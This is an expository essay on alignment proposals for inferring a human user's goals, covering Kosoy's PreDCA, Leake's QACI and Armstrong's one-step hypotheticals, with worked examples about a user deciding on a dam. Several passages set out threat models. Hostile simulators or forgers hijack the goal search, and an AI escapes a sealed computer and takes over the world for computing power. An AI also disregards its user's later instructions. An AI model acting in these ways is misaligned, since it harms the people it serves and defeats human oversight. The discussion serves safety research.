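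To find out whether the world is running a program, the AI checks whether the world would look different if the program had given a different output. Suppose a robot turns left when a program returns 0 and right when it returns 1. Changing the output would change where the robot goes, so something in the world must be running the program. The same test applies to Maria, if we think of her as a program that takes in what she has seen and heard and returns what she does. If that program answered "yes" instead of "no" to an offer for her field, a contract would have her signature on it.

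The test can also give a partial answer. Say a sluice gate opens with probability 0.9 if a program returns 0, and 0.2 if it returns 1. The two probability distributions overlap by 0.2 for an open gate and 0.1 for a closed one, or 0.3 in total, so the chance that the world is not running the program is at most 30 per cent.

The AI can sometimes establish that a program is running, but it can never rule this out, because a closer look at the world might reveal something that depends on the program.

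In theory, the test works even if the AI's model has no separate representation of Maria. A hypothesis can describe the valley in terms of atoms, fields or people, as long as the AI can tell what would change if a program's output were different. But the AI would have to apply the test to an enormous number of programs, and Kosoy and Appel give no practical way to do this.

### From precursors to the user

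The definition of a precursor includes far too much. Maria's cat is a precursor if it could have chewed through the power cable, and so are distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth long ago. The definition can also exclude Maria herself, because some hypotheses may imply that she was certain to switch the AI on. Supposing that she leaves it off then contradicts the hypothesis, and the calculation has no usable result. Kosoy proposes that the AI also consider slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis, which leave Maria's choice open.

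The definition excludes agents that exist only because of what the AI does, so the AI can't create a person who is easy to please and treat her as its user. It also gains nothing by manipulating Maria, because the goals that count are the ones she had before the AI started running. ARC's chain of delegates could get similar protection only by having people in one possible future judge another.

The third step is meant to filter out hostile hypotheses, and Christiano's definition had no such filter. For example, the AI might consider a hypothesis in which beings in another universe are simulating the valley. Those beings could have stopped the simulation before anyone built the AI, so they are precursors too. If the AI can tell that they are not humans, animals or earlier AIs, it discards the whole hypothesis, however short it is.

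The proposal then depends on how well the AI classifies its precursors. Kosoy suggested using their intelligence, the computing power available to them and a very rough model of humans from neuroscience. She admitted she had no concrete plan for a good enough classifier, because building one would require knowledge from outside computer science.

She later added a way to single out the user. The AI considers what would happen if one agent acted at random, and measures how much another agent's observations would reveal about those actions. Maria reads everything the AI displays, and the AI receives her reply within seconds. The AI would take much longer to affect the aliens and be affected by them in return. The user is the precursor with the tightest loop of this kind. This seems a sensible way to exclude aliens, but it picks out whoever is at the keyboard, so if a technician runs the AI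 on Maria's behalf, the AI may serve the technician instead of her.

### Scoring Maria's possible goals

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it might face. To infer Maria's goals, the AI compares her policy with policies drawn at random. It gives each possible utility function U this weight:

weight of U ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy does at least as well by U as Maria's does]

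K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. The numerator is the simplicity prior. The denominator is small if Maria is unusually good at achieving U, because few random policies would do as well. The rule therefore favours simple goals that she pursues well.

Take the Maria who buys cigarettes on workdays, and suppose the AI is comparing two goals:

| Possible goal | Description | Chance that a random policy does as well | Weight |
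|---|---|---|---|
| Good health | 20 bits | 1 in 2¹⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰ |
| Good health, plus cigarettes on workdays | 24 bits | 1 in 2¹⁶ | 2⁻²⁴ × 2¹⁶ = 2⁻⁸ |

The second goal scores four times as high as the first. Adding the cigarettes makes the goal 4 bits longer, which divides its score by 16, but it also makes Maria's success 64 times harder to match by chance.

A third candidate, a utility function that values everything equally, would have a higher weight than both. It might take 3 bits to describe, and every policy does equally well by it, so its weight would be 2⁻³. On these figures, the AI should conclude that Maria isn't pursuing anything. The scheme uses the same comparison to decide which programs are agents. A program counts as an agent only if a goal explains enough of what it does to outweigh the length of the goal's description. If only one random policy in 2⁶⁰ did as well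 as Maria's by the 24-bit goal, that goal's weight would be 2³⁶ and she would easily count as an agent.

The rule also gives little weight to the perverse Maria from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, who wants the opposite of everything she does. Nearly every random policy would achieve this reversed goal better than she does, so if reversing the 24-bit goal takes one more bit, the reversed goal has a weight of about 2⁻²⁵, which is 131,072 times smaller than 2⁻⁸. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy rejects their conclusion that behaviour alone can't show what someone wants. But the rule's answer depends on the assumption, also built into Ku's program, that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

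A reader of a summary of PreDCA found a harder case, the goal "act exactly as Maria's brain would". This goal takes many bits to describe, but a random policy would almost never match it. Suppose, for example, that Maria makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices and a 600-bit program reproduces them all. If every sequence of choices is equally likely, a random policy has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of copying her, so the copying goal has a weight of 2⁴⁰⁰. Suppose also that a sensible goal takes 50 bits to describe, and one policy in 2³⁰⁰ serves it as well as she does. That goal has a weight of only 2²⁵⁰.

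Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior instead, which makes policies with short programs more likely. The chance that a random policy copies Maria then rises to roughly 1 in 2⁶⁰⁰, and the weight of the copying goal falls to about 1. The sensible goal can now outweigh it if Maria serves the sensible goal better than most simple programs would. If one draw in 2¹²⁰ served that goal as well as she does, the goal's weight would be 2⁷⁰. The result therefore depends heavily on how somebody chooses to define a random policy.

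People also act irrationally, and some critics conclude that they have no utility function to infer. Kosoy is unconvinced because people who learn that something they do is irrational usually recognize it as a mistake and change, unless it is too minor to bother about. She takes this as evidence that irrationality comes from limited information, limited computing power or noise, and not from what people value. The scoring rule allows for such mistakes, since it doesn't require Maria's policy to be the best possible. But it has trouble with mistakes that are regular and easy to describe. It counted the workday cigarettes as something she wants because they are regular.

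### A simulator in the user's place

Martín Soto, another researcher, asked Kosoy whether the hostile simulators might be able to pose as the user, since they control the simulated valley. He thought they could make their own connection to the AI slightly tighter than Maria's, or move her outside the limit for being a user and put themselves inside it.

Kosoy replied that the simulators don't have this much freedom. The AI rejects any hypothesis that conflicts with what it observes, so the simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can see, including its exchanges with Maria. She and the AI must therefore respond to each other as closely in the simulation as they do in the real valley.

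But the AI can't observe everything. Soto suggested that the simulators could make tiny changes in places the AI has not yet looked, such as parts of Maria's brain, so that her reactions reach the AI slightly later. Kosoy answered that a small delay would leave Maria inside the limit. She was more concerned about simulators who model Maria so roughly that the AI no longer recognizes her as an agent. The AI might then have to accept rough versions of agents as possible users. Or any rough version that behaves enough like Maria might itself be an agent with similar goals, which would avoid the problem. Kosoy thought it would take more mathematics to find out.

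Soto also doubted that any procedure designed by humans could exclude every possible trick, because there are so many. Kosoy pointed out that cryptographers have protocols that, under certain assumptions, resist all attacks, despite the vast range of possible attacks. This is a good answer to the claim that variety alone makes defence impossible, but it doesn't show that PreDCA has such a defence. Kosoy said only that she hoped to turn her informal arguments into a theorem.

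One route to that theorem is Kosoy's conjecture that two agents will reach compatible beliefs if they live in the same universe, can each see what the other sees, and start from similar assumptions. If the AI has good reason to believe that distant beings are simulating the valley, then so does Maria, because a simulation detailed enough to fool the AI indefinitely must contain a detailed Maria. The AI would end up only with hypotheses that she should also accept, and she would be the user in all of them, so it might not need a filter for hostile hypotheses. But the conjecture may hold only for agents with similar goals. In that case, the AI would have to share Maria's goals before it could rely on the argument that it will come to share them.

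Soto's last question was about how the AI learns. No real system can examine every hypothesis, so the AI would use shortcuts. A process with its own goals might develop in those shortcuts and favour hypotheses that describe Maria slightly wrongly. Kosoy replied that the AI would use a learning algorithm with a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it very probably finds the correct hypothesis. Soto accepted this. This requirement means that developers could not simply give PreDCA as a goal to whatever capable AI they already have.

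### Preferring that something not exist

Because the theory can't establish that a program isn't running, it limits what an agent can want. Kosoy and Appel found that running more programs can never make the world worse by the agent's preferences, a constraint they call the monotonicity principle. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst possible outcome, and extra copies never make things worse because only the best-off copy counts. For an agent that cares about the valley, nothing can be worse than the destruction of everything that matters there.

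Human preferences don't seem to work like this. Maria may believe that a valley full of people in endless agony would be worse than an empty one. An AI that obeys the principle can't share this preference, no matter how accurately it identifies Maria and infers her goals.

The response Kosoy and Appel found most plausible was that perfect agents of this kind must obey the principle, but humans are not such agents, because evolution never required them to be. They also considered that the theory might be wrong, or that an agent can never be certain that death is the end, so it may rate death above the worst thing it can imagine. Another response was to accept the principle and its odd consequences.

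Kosoy later called this the strongest objection to the theory, and said every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. Work on the theory in 2025 aimed to remove the principle, so that an agent could prefer that some programs never run. PreDCA needs that change or something like it, because an AI can't assist people if it can't hold their goals.

Kosoy still works on the scheme. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renamed it Physicalist Superimitation, and she now calls it computational superimitation. She hopes somebody will eventually use it to build a superintelligent AI, but only once the theory is much further developed and researchers have tested its assumptions on small models. Even then, she would want to wait unless other projects were about to produce an unsafe superintelligence and refused to pause. She supports a global moratorium that would apply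 to her own group.

### Two plans for learned networks

PreDCA assumes that the AI has explicit hypotheses it can break into parts, but a neural network's world model is a large set of numbers. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), written during a training programme for alignment researchers, adapts Kosoy's ideas to AIs built from neural networks. It assumes that the first very capable AI will resemble EfficientZero, a system that learns a model of its surroundings and searches that model for good actions.

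The makers would first train the world model only to predict observations. A component called the Agentometer would look for agents in it, and another program would recognize the operator, the person the AI is meant to serve. The makers would use these to estimate the operator's policy. The Utiliscope would then apply Kosoy's scoring rule to find her likely goals. The makers would attach the part that chooses actions only when those goals looked good enough.

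The Utiliscope could use predictions of Maria's behaviour as well as records of it. A world model that has learned psychology, neuroscience and moral philosophy can predict what she would do in situations she has never faced.

Only a toy version exists so far, with a few possible goals, policies and environments. The plan does not explain, even in principle, how to identify all the programs that a real network's world model represents. The Agentometer might also give the wrong agents the highest scores. A chess program pursues a simple goal extremely well, and even a thermometer could score higher than a person. Kosoy's precursor test would remove some of these, leaving fewer candidates for the program that recognizes the operator to check.

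By the end of the project, one author thought the main danger was that learned parts of the system would develop goals of their own. Another had come to doubt that a system built from separate parts would be the first to reach general intelligence. A reader asked why the plan needed so much mathematics. If the makers could find agents in the network, they could find Maria more easily by watching which agent became active when the AI talked to the operator. They would still need the Utiliscope unless the network stored her goals in a form they could read.

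Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI might work like a human brain, has a plan that doesn't involve looking for Maria. He imagines an AI in which one part produces thoughts and another gives each thought a value, as he believes happens in the brain. He compares this to a person whose hero tells them that the moon is wonderful. The person comes to feel strongly positive about the idea of the moon and about plans that involve it, from collecting moon-themed cards to going there. Byrnes would do the same to an AI with the concept of human flourishing. Once the AI had learned the concept, its makers would find the corresponding activity in the network and give that activity a very high value.

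Developers might find the AI's concept of human flourishing by recording the network's activity when somebody in a video says "human flourishing". Byrnes points out that this activity might instead represent the concept of a person saying those words, so he would have them study when it occurs and what it is connected to before relying on it. They would also have to act after the AI understood human flourishing but before it was able and willing to resist them.

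Byrnes doesn't claim that the plan would work. As the AI learns more, it may find that "human flourishing" splits into several ideas, and it would then decide for itself which to care about. It will also come to value the means of promoting flourishing for their own sake, and might come to prefer them. It might even prevent people from changing themselves very much, because the result would no longer look like *human* flourishing. Byrnes chose this concept over Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition because human flourishing has recognizable examples in the world, while he had no idea what extrapolated volition would look like in practice. Relying on existing examples makes the concept easier to find but leaves out the reflection that Yudkowsky wanted.

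### Taking Maria's goals as they are

Inferring Maria's goals without asking her a question avoids several problems from earlier proposals. Nobody has to specify an imaginary month, and no simulated Maria can realize that she is hypothetical. The AI can also correct for her false beliefs without consulting her. Suppose she supports the dam because she thinks nobody lives in the lower valley any more. If the AI has correctly inferred that she doesn't want to drive people from their homes, it can combine this goal with its own knowledge that forty families live there and decide against the dam. For the same reason, it would give Yudkowsky's Fred box B.

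Maria's goals are harder to correct. She may never have considered whether people who will live in the valley a century from now matter. After a month's thought she might decide that they do, but an AI that infers her goals from how she acts now may find that she gives them no weight. PreDCA would also have served the goals of the ancient Greeks, which included glorious deaths in battle.

Kosoy's rule indirectly includes some reflection, because a policy covers every situation, including what Maria would do after reading the engineers' reports or talking to the families. But the rule doesn't treat those situations as a better guide to her goals than any others. Ku's program would let her wish to stop smoking override her craving. In Kosoy's scheme, the wish counts only through its effect on what Maria does, and in the example she smoked anyway.

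The AI might infer that Maria wants to keep learning and changing her mind. It would then have a reason to leave the hard decisions open, much as ARC's AI does. But it could infer this only if she already had that goal strongly enough for it to show. The AI would help her neighbour stay as he is, because he never wants to become someone who could support a dam.

PreDCA is also path-dependent, because Maria's goals on the day she switches on the AI depend on what has happened to her and in what order. A proposal that simulates her reflection could compare several orders, but PreDCA can use only the life she has lived.

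The real Maria will also keep changing after the AI starts. If she tells it on Friday to stop work on the dam, it can treat this as evidence about what she wanted before Monday, when she switched it on, but it doesn't have to obey. One of Kosoy's main concerns is that once the AI is confident it has found the right people, it defers to them only as far as the goals it has inferred require. She thinks sufficiently good tools for examining the AI's reasoning would make this less worrying, presumably because its makers could see what goals it had inferred for Maria before letting it act.

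## Leake's proposal to change a question asked in the past

Kosoy's AI serves the goals Maria had before it started running, so it gains nothing by manipulating her afterwards. Tamsin Leake, another alignment researcher, wanted to keep that protection. But Kosoy's AI has to recognize Maria among everything the world is computing, and Leake doubted that the mathematics would reliably pick out the right part of Maria's mind, or even distinguish Maria from a nearby fly. She proposed that the AI instead look for something simpler than a mind, a file on Maria's computer, and work out what Maria would have written in reply if the file had contained a different question.

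Leake calls the scheme a question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. In the part that really happens, a program fills a one-gigabyte question file with random data on a Monday, some of it from Maria's webcam. Maria sees only noise when she opens the file. A week later she saves a second file, the answer file, and the AI starts only after that. Its goal depends on what Maria would have saved in the answer file if the question file had contained a question about how the AI should act.

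What Maria actually saves hardly matters, because the AI uses the files to locate her. Once it knows who had them, it can learn about her in other ways, such as by talking to her or scanning her brain. One reader thought a single exchange was far too little to learn a person from, but the AI isn't meant to learn Maria's values from her reply to a gigabyte of noise.

### From possible worlds to a new answer

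Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* builds up the definition through a conversation between characters from a Japanese animated series. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* gives the full mathematics.

Leake's proposal starts with every universe that a computer program could generate. Simpler starting states get more weight, and so do earlier moments. A moment's weight falls roughly with the square of the number of steps before it, so a moment a million steps in has about a trillionth of the weight of the first. If the weight halved at every step instead, that moment would have about 1/10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ of it. Leake admits that other formulas would work and that she had to pick something. One reader found the choice arbitrary.

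To narrow down the universes, the makers save two more files that describe our world in detail, perhaps including a copy of Wikipedia and the AI's own code. They save one before the question file exists and the other between then and when the AI starts. A universe counts only to the extent that the search can find all these files in it, in the right order.

The next part finds the question file. The search tries pairs of programs, f and g. The first splits the state of the world, w, into the file, b, and everything else, τ. The second puts a file and everything else back together. The pair has to satisfy two conditions:

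f(w) = (b, τ)

f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ), for every file b′ as long as b

Suppose the whole world is the row of digits 01101100 and the file is 1011, in the third to sixth places. Then f returns 1011 along with its surroundings, the 01 before it and the 00 after it. If we give g the file 0000 and the same surroundings, it returns the row 01000000. Applying f to this row must return 0000 and the same surroundings. The same must hold for all sixteen possible four-digit files.

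The second condition rules out a program that ignores the world and contains a copy of the file, because that program would still return 1011 after the swap. Another program could read some other gigabyte on Maria's disk and combine it with a fixed key that turns it into the question file. That program could satisfy both conditions, but its key would be about eight billion bits long, so it would have almost no weight under the simplicity prior that Leake and Persson use. This is why the file has to be long and random. A 20-bit file would appear by chance about 7.6 million times on a one-terabyte disk of random data.

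The search also favours programs that run quickly and swaps that leave the world's past much as it was. Once it has a suitable pair, the AI can easily make the swap by considering g(b′, τ), where b′ is a request such as "return a good scoring of actions", with zeros filling the rest of the gigabyte. Everything else is as it was on Monday. If the original noise came from quantum measurements, this altered world might exist, because on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. *QACI: the problem of blob location, causality and counterfactuals* suggests that swapping the file might then just mean finding the branch where the noise came out as that request.

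The last part follows the altered world forward and looks for the answer file. Nobody knows in advance what this file contains, so a simple search would return whichever strings are easiest to find. Maria's computer therefore attaches a signature to her answer, a code of 2³¹ bits (about 268 megabytes) calculated from the answer and the question. The signature makes even a one-word answer long enough to be hard to match by accident. It must also take too much computation for the search programs to produce, so that they can only get a signed answer by finding it in the world. Leake and Persson suggest that signing might need a quantum computer, while the AI runs on an ordinary one.

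Maria's answer is a formula that gives each action a score between 0 and 1. The search usually finds several candidate answers, discards any that are not valid formulas, and takes a weighted average of the rest. Suppose 60 per cent of the weight is on Maria's real answer and 40 per cent is on junk, but only one percentage point of that junk is a valid formula. Her answer then gets 60/61 of the remaining weight, or about 98 per cent.

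The AI takes the highest-scoring action it can find and then stops. Leake suggests the action could be a single command typed into a computer. She expects this command to build and launch a better AI, designed to do what Maria's formula rewards.

### Three rounds of the same week

A week is too short to decide what a powerful AI should do. Maria can get more time because her formula may refer to another interval, with a question she writes herself. Suppose she has three rounds to think about the dam.

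In the first round, she opens the file on Monday and finds a request to score the AI's actions. She spends the week listing what she would need to know. Her answer is a formula that calls for a second round, in which the question file contains her list and a request for notes on the engineers' report.

The second round begins on the same Monday. This Maria remembers nothing of the first round, but she finds a list in her own style and follows it. By the end of the week she has eleven pages of notes and doubts the flood figures. She calls for a third round, with her notes in the question file and a request for a hydrologist she works with to check the figures.

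It is Monday again, and Maria takes the figures to the hydrologist, who spends three days on them and finds that a smaller dam upstream would stop most of the floods. Maria is now ready to state a goal, so she begins her answer file with an agreed phrase that means she has finished. The formula after it scores signing the contract at 0.1, doing nothing at 0.4, and asking the valley's residents about the smaller dam at 0.9. If those are the only three actions, the AI asks the residents.

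None of these weeks took place, and the AI only has to estimate where they would lead. The makers set the first question and Maria writes the others, so the AI writes none of them.

ARC's chain of delegates moves forward through Maria's future, so she ages and changes along the way. In QACI she starts every round from the same point, so her character can't drift over a thousand rounds, though her notes can. She knows about earlier rounds only through the question file, which holds about a billion letters. One reader compared this to regularly wiping her memory. She could save space by putting a program in the file that helps her organize what she has learned. Even so, what she writes in the second round may determine what seems important in the two-hundredth. Leake accepts that strange ideas might spread through the notes because something about them leads Maria to keep copying them. In an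 early discussion of the plan, Leake's only answer was that this seemed unlikely.

Maria could also ask for fifty lines of rounds, each beginning with a different thought, and have a later round compare the results to see whether the order of the arguments about the floods and the families mattered. Her formulas can include calculations that no real computer could finish, because the definition only requires that they have a result. The next Maria would find that result in her question file.

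Unlike Kosoy's scheme, QACI gives Maria time to reflect before she states a goal. One character in Leake's dialogue worries that the AI will still lock in the values of somebody from the past. Another character replies that a reasonable person would ask for a future in which people can go on reflecting and choosing their values. Many people probably would, but it depends on whom the makers choose. If Maria's neighbour sat at the computer, he might ask the AI to stop anyone in the valley from ever changing their mind about the dam.

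### False matches and forged copies

An AI that questioned the living Maria could steer her, but in QACI the interval is over before the AI starts, so the AI can't choose what she reads that week, interrupt her or threaten her. This is the proposal's best feature, and it would hold however capable the AI became.

But the AI's goal depends on where the search finds the interval, and later events can affect that. Once running, the AI might fill the future with copies of Maria's question file, each followed by a signed answer that suited it. If these copies were easier to find than the original, the search might select them instead. *QACI: the problem of blob location, causality and counterfactuals* therefore requires the question to come before the answer, and the answer to come before the AI. Leake and Persson also have the search prefer the moments closest in time, since the first signed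 answer after the question is probably Maria's.

The order of events gives less protection against beings elsewhere who simulate the whole sequence, including the start of the AI. These are the hostile hypotheses that threatened Christiano's definition. Leake separates such forgeries from accidental matches, which she hopes will mostly cancel out. She says forgeries are tougher, and hopes that Maria will work out during her rounds how to deal with them. She also suggests combining the scores with a bargaining rule called Rose, which is meant to make threats less effective. Maria can help only if the search has already given her a good share of the weight, because if it has found a forger in her place, the forger writes the answer.

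One of Leake's corrections could make a false match worse. She rescales the answers that follow from each possible position of the question file, so that a hypothesis doesn't lose weight because Maria's answer was hard to find. But if a false position leads by chance to one valid formula, that formula gets the position's full weight.

Forgers may also be able to use quantum mechanics. If every result of a measurement happens in some branch, a distant forger can fill a file with quantum noise, and in one branch out of 2 to the power of eight billion, it will match Maria's exactly. Making the file longer wouldn't help if Maria's noise was also quantum, because the branches in which she holds that file would become rarer by the same factor. A copy of Wikipedia should be harder to forge this way, since in Maria's world it came from people, not noise. Leake isn't confident about any of this and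 asked for someone who understands physics better to work out whether distant AIs could forge every file the makers might use.

### What Maria should do when the file makes sense

Maria has to know the plan before the interval begins. She expects to find random data. The words "return a good scoring of actions" take up 256 bits, so the chance that random data would begin with them is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. If she finds them, either somebody has tampered with her computer or she is living in a week that an AI is only considering. She loses a week by doing the work in the first case, but in the second her answer may determine what happens in the real valley.

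Christiano hoped that the people in ARC's chain would never realize their position, but Leake relies on Maria realizing hers at once. In the dialogue, one character asks whether this would drive Maria mad. Another answers that the characters are all fictional too, and that a sensible fictional person tries to influence the more real world in which someone is imagining her. She says that some people understand this well enough to act on it, and that she is one of them.

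That is a claim about how someone would behave in a situation nobody has been in. Maria is at least in an easier position than Christiano's simulated person, because she is at home in a familiar valley and has to stay on task for only a week. But she may care more about that week than about a world she will never see, and spend the week with her family. In the third round she would also have to explain the file to the hydrologist, or get his help without telling him what it was for.

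Maria may also wonder what happens to her when the week ends. If the AI predicts her in enough detail, it may create a person and then discard her. Leake answers that a well-designed AI would take care of such people, and could store them or compute them again later so they could go on living. If Leake were the user, she would accept her own deaths in the simulations to improve the chances of saving the world. Maria might feel differently and use her answer to bargain for her survival.

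Another critic doubted that the altered week is well defined. On Monday, an intelligible request appears on a computer that nobody has touched, with no history to explain it. As the rounds continue, the AI has to reason about increasingly strange files. If the rule for imagining such changes is wrong, the goal will be wrong too. Leake thinks the mathematics always gives some result, although it may not be the intended one.

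### Accidents along the chain

The longer the chain, the more likely an accident becomes. A reader imagined a lorry hitting the user a few million rounds in, or the user dropping a coffee cup on the keyboard and the AI treating the resulting rubbish as a formula. If each week-long round has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident, a chain of 10,000 rounds has about a 37 per cent chance of finishing without one. Leake proposes having several Marias work on every round, so that those in the next round can ignore a missing or garbled answer. With two Marias whose accidents are independent, the chance that both fail in the same round is 1 in 100 million, and the chain has a 99.99 per cent chance of finishing.

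Accidents in reruns of the same week are not fully independent. If a storm was going to cut off the valley's electricity that Wednesday, it would do so in every round, whatever Maria wrote on Monday. The makers would know about the storm because it would have hit the real week too. Before they start the AI, they can check that the real Maria got through the interval safely, but this check would miss anything that happens only because the question is different.

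The search can also find the wrong question file, and the chance of this would build up along the chain if every round repeated the search. Leake has the first round pass on the file's location for later rounds to reuse.

Her remedies would work less well against another AI. Because of small differences between the rounds, somebody in one of them might build a dangerous AI during the week. That AI could realize that it was inside a prediction, break into Maria's computer and write the answer itself. Having a thousand Marias check one another might not help, because the AI could take over all of their computers. Leake included this in the dialogue's list of open problems, where one character admits that she hadn't thought of it. An interval shorter than a week would reduce the risk. A reader suggested a six-month interval with the whole field of alignment research taking part, which would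 give better thinkers more time but also increase the risk.

### A definition nobody can calculate

No computer could carry out the search through every universe. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* calls an earlier version "highly uncomputable" and proposes approximating it with something like logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Like Christiano, Leake expects the AI to make useful guesses about a result it can't calculate.

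The AI might do something dangerous before its guesses were good enough. In an early story about QACI, the AI takes over the world "very carefully" to get more computing power, so that it can make better guesses about its goal. Leake, like a defender of Christiano's definition, thought the AI could already guess that its user would dislike damage. One reader feared instead that the AI would be so unsure of its goal that it would never act.

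Her later design keeps the AI in a sealed computer until it produces its one action. The AI's only goal is a high score for that action. Leake says that if it could get out, it would take over the world and kill everyone to obtain more computing power. The design is therefore safe only if the seal holds against an AI clever enough to estimate the outcome of thousands of imaginary weeks. A reader of the dialogue objected that the plan would not work at all until the AI was far beyond human ability. He preferred a system that its makers could start at a low level and improve gradually.

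The makers would also need to know how to give an AI a formula as its goal. Orthogonal, the organization Leake founded, treated this as the second half of its plan, with QACI as the best candidate for the formula. One critic thought the second half was the hard part. A defender answered that finding a goal that would lead to a good future if an AI followed it would still be progress. Leake asked people with ideas about the second half to contact her privately instead of publishing, because she thought the ideas could help somebody build a dangerous AI.

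### The programme at Orthogonal

Leake founded Orthogonal, a European non-profit, in 2023. QACI was its main project, and in *Orthogonal* Leake expected significant progress within "months to years". One reader who had at first dismissed the group donated $15,000. He still thought the group had a low chance of making a difference, but found its ideas unusual enough to be worth pursuing.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) still lists QACI as an active line of research. It gives Leake and Persson as the main contributors and reports $55,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. The only 2024 work it lists is on a "benign prior", a set of starting weights that hostile hypotheses could not exploit. It is unclear how far the project got in 2025 and 2026.

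## Armstrong's short hypothetical questions

Leake's Maria can go through the same week a thousand times before she states a goal. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that so much reflection could be dangerous. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, he imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate and, once he is, wants to be more compassionate still. Eventually he values insects as much as humans. At the next step he values rocks as much, and then he removes the humans because of the damage they can do to mountains.

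Armstrong's 2019 research agenda therefore requires hardly any reflection. The AI predicts how Maria, as she is now, would react to a very large number of short questions, and builds its goal from these predicted reactions.

### Preferences nobody is thinking about

*One-step hypothetical preferences* begins with the observation that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. While writing it, Armstrong was thinking about how to explain his idea, not about his political beliefs or taste in music, though he could have called either to mind if asked. Similarly, translators know much more than they could list, and that knowledge comes out only when they have a sentence to translate.

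His set-up has four parts:

- **M** is a mental model, which covers only a few features of the world. When Maria thinks about the dam, M might contain whether somebody builds it and whether the forty families keep their homes, but nothing about the price of concrete.
- **S** is a set of situations in that model. It fixes some features and leaves the others open, as in "the dam is there and the families are gone". A separate rule links S to the possible worlds that fit it.
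- **J(S₁, S₂)** is a judgement. It is positive if Maria thinks S₁ is better and negative if she thinks S₂ is better, and its size is how strongly she feels. Swapping the two situations reverses the sign, so J(S₁, S₂) = −J(S₂, S₁).
- **f(h) = (M, J)** is the map the AI needs. For each short intervention h, such as a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background, it gives the model and the judgement that h would bring to Maria's mind.

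Maria would only have to think her answer, not give it. The AI doesn't actually send the emails. Nobody could try every possible intervention on her, so the AI estimates f from whatever else it knows.

This places her preferences inside her head, which is how Armstrong avoids the problem he and Mindermann identified, that behaviour alone can't show what someone wants. The AI then has to find the mental models in her brain. Armstrong would test each guess by what it predicts. If a pattern of neural activity stands for rabbits, it should predict that a rabbit is nearby or that Maria is about to mention one. He considers finding these models the more important half of the project, although people argue more about the other half, combining the judgements.

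### What the limits prevent

An intervention has to be short. A two-hour film about drowned children might turn Maria into a supporter of the dam, but the AI would learn how the film can change her and very little about what she wanted before she saw it.

The question also has to be the first intervention in its period, so that no earlier question has influenced Maria. In the example of the two arguments, her verdict depended on whether she heard about the floods or the families first. Armstrong's AI would consider one Maria who hears only about the floods and another who hears only about the families, and record both judgements. The judgements still conflict, and the AI has to deal with that when it combines them, but neither argument can affect how she hears the other.

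The period might be a week, which is long enough to include moments when she has time to think and short enough that she remains much the same person.

Within these limits, the AI can still ask about things Maria has never considered. Armstrong calls such a question a one-step hypothetical. His example is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if somebody discovered a living tribe of them today. He describes such questions as a minimal first step towards coherent extrapolated volition, because they ask what she would think about a new problem without making her any cleverer. A one-step hypothetical could also make Maria think briefly about the people of the next century, whom Kosoy's scheme might ignore.

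Even a short question can prompt a long train of thought. *Simple and composite partial preferences* uses the example of a relic that somebody could save by sacrificing a human life. One person might immediately judge that no object of merely sentimental value is worth a life. Another might judge that something millions have worshipped is worth one life, or even ten. Each makes a single comparison in a single model. If someone instead weighs several considerations before answering, the answer mixes several preferences, and the AI has to separate them.

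### The price of a violin

Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines working out what someone would pay for a small violin. The answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the question describes the violin, accurately, as handmade. These invented prices have the same average:

| When the question comes | "A small violin" | "A small handmade violin" |
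|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3, 4 | 5, 6 |
| Midday | 4, 5 | 6, 7 |
| Evening | 7 | 8 |

Only two of the ten prices come from the evening, when Maria would pay most. If the AI counts the three times of day equally, the average rises to about 5.8. The average is 6.4 for the "handmade" questions alone and 4.6 for the others. If Maria thinks she judges best in the morning, the figure might be 4.5. The right figure can't be determined from the prices, so Armstrong would consult Maria's higher-order preferences. She may care about craftsmanship, or she may just have a warm feeling when she hears the word "handmade".

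An AI that couldn't simulate Maria could ask the real Maria only one or two questions before her attitude to the violin changed. But it might have learned from her other purchases that she usually offers 2 above her average in the evening and 0.9 above it for anything handmade. If she then offers 8 for the handmade violin one evening, the AI can estimate her average at 8 − 2 − 0.9 = 5.1, which is much closer to 5.5.

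One reader asked why Armstrong treated the later answers as the contaminated ones, since people usually expect their opinions to improve as they think. This is a good objection, because Armstrong's rule excludes useful memories along with hints. By the tenth question, Maria may be responding to hints in the first nine, or she may have remembered what her cousin paid for a violin.

### Adding up contradictory answers

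The AI then turns these judgements into one utility function. It groups similar judgements, extends them to situations Maria hasn't considered, puts them on a common scale, weights each by how strongly she holds it, and adds them up. Higher-order preferences can raise or lower these weights. Armstrong thinks preferences about what sort of person to be are more fragile, so by default the AI combines them differently, trying not to sacrifice any of them too heavily.

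*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs. The robot rates a cube in the right bin as 20 better than a cube in the wrong bin. But it also rates the right bin as 12 better than the floor, and the floor as 12 better than the wrong bin, which implies a difference of 24 between the bins. The method reconciles these ratings with a difference of about 20.9.

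For Maria, suppose the short questions produce three preferences about the dam. Each gives 1 to the best option and 0 to the worst:

| Preference | Weight | Large dam | Small dam upstream | No dam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people die in floods | 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The families keep their homes | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| She keeps her view of the river | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 6 | 9.8 | 7 |

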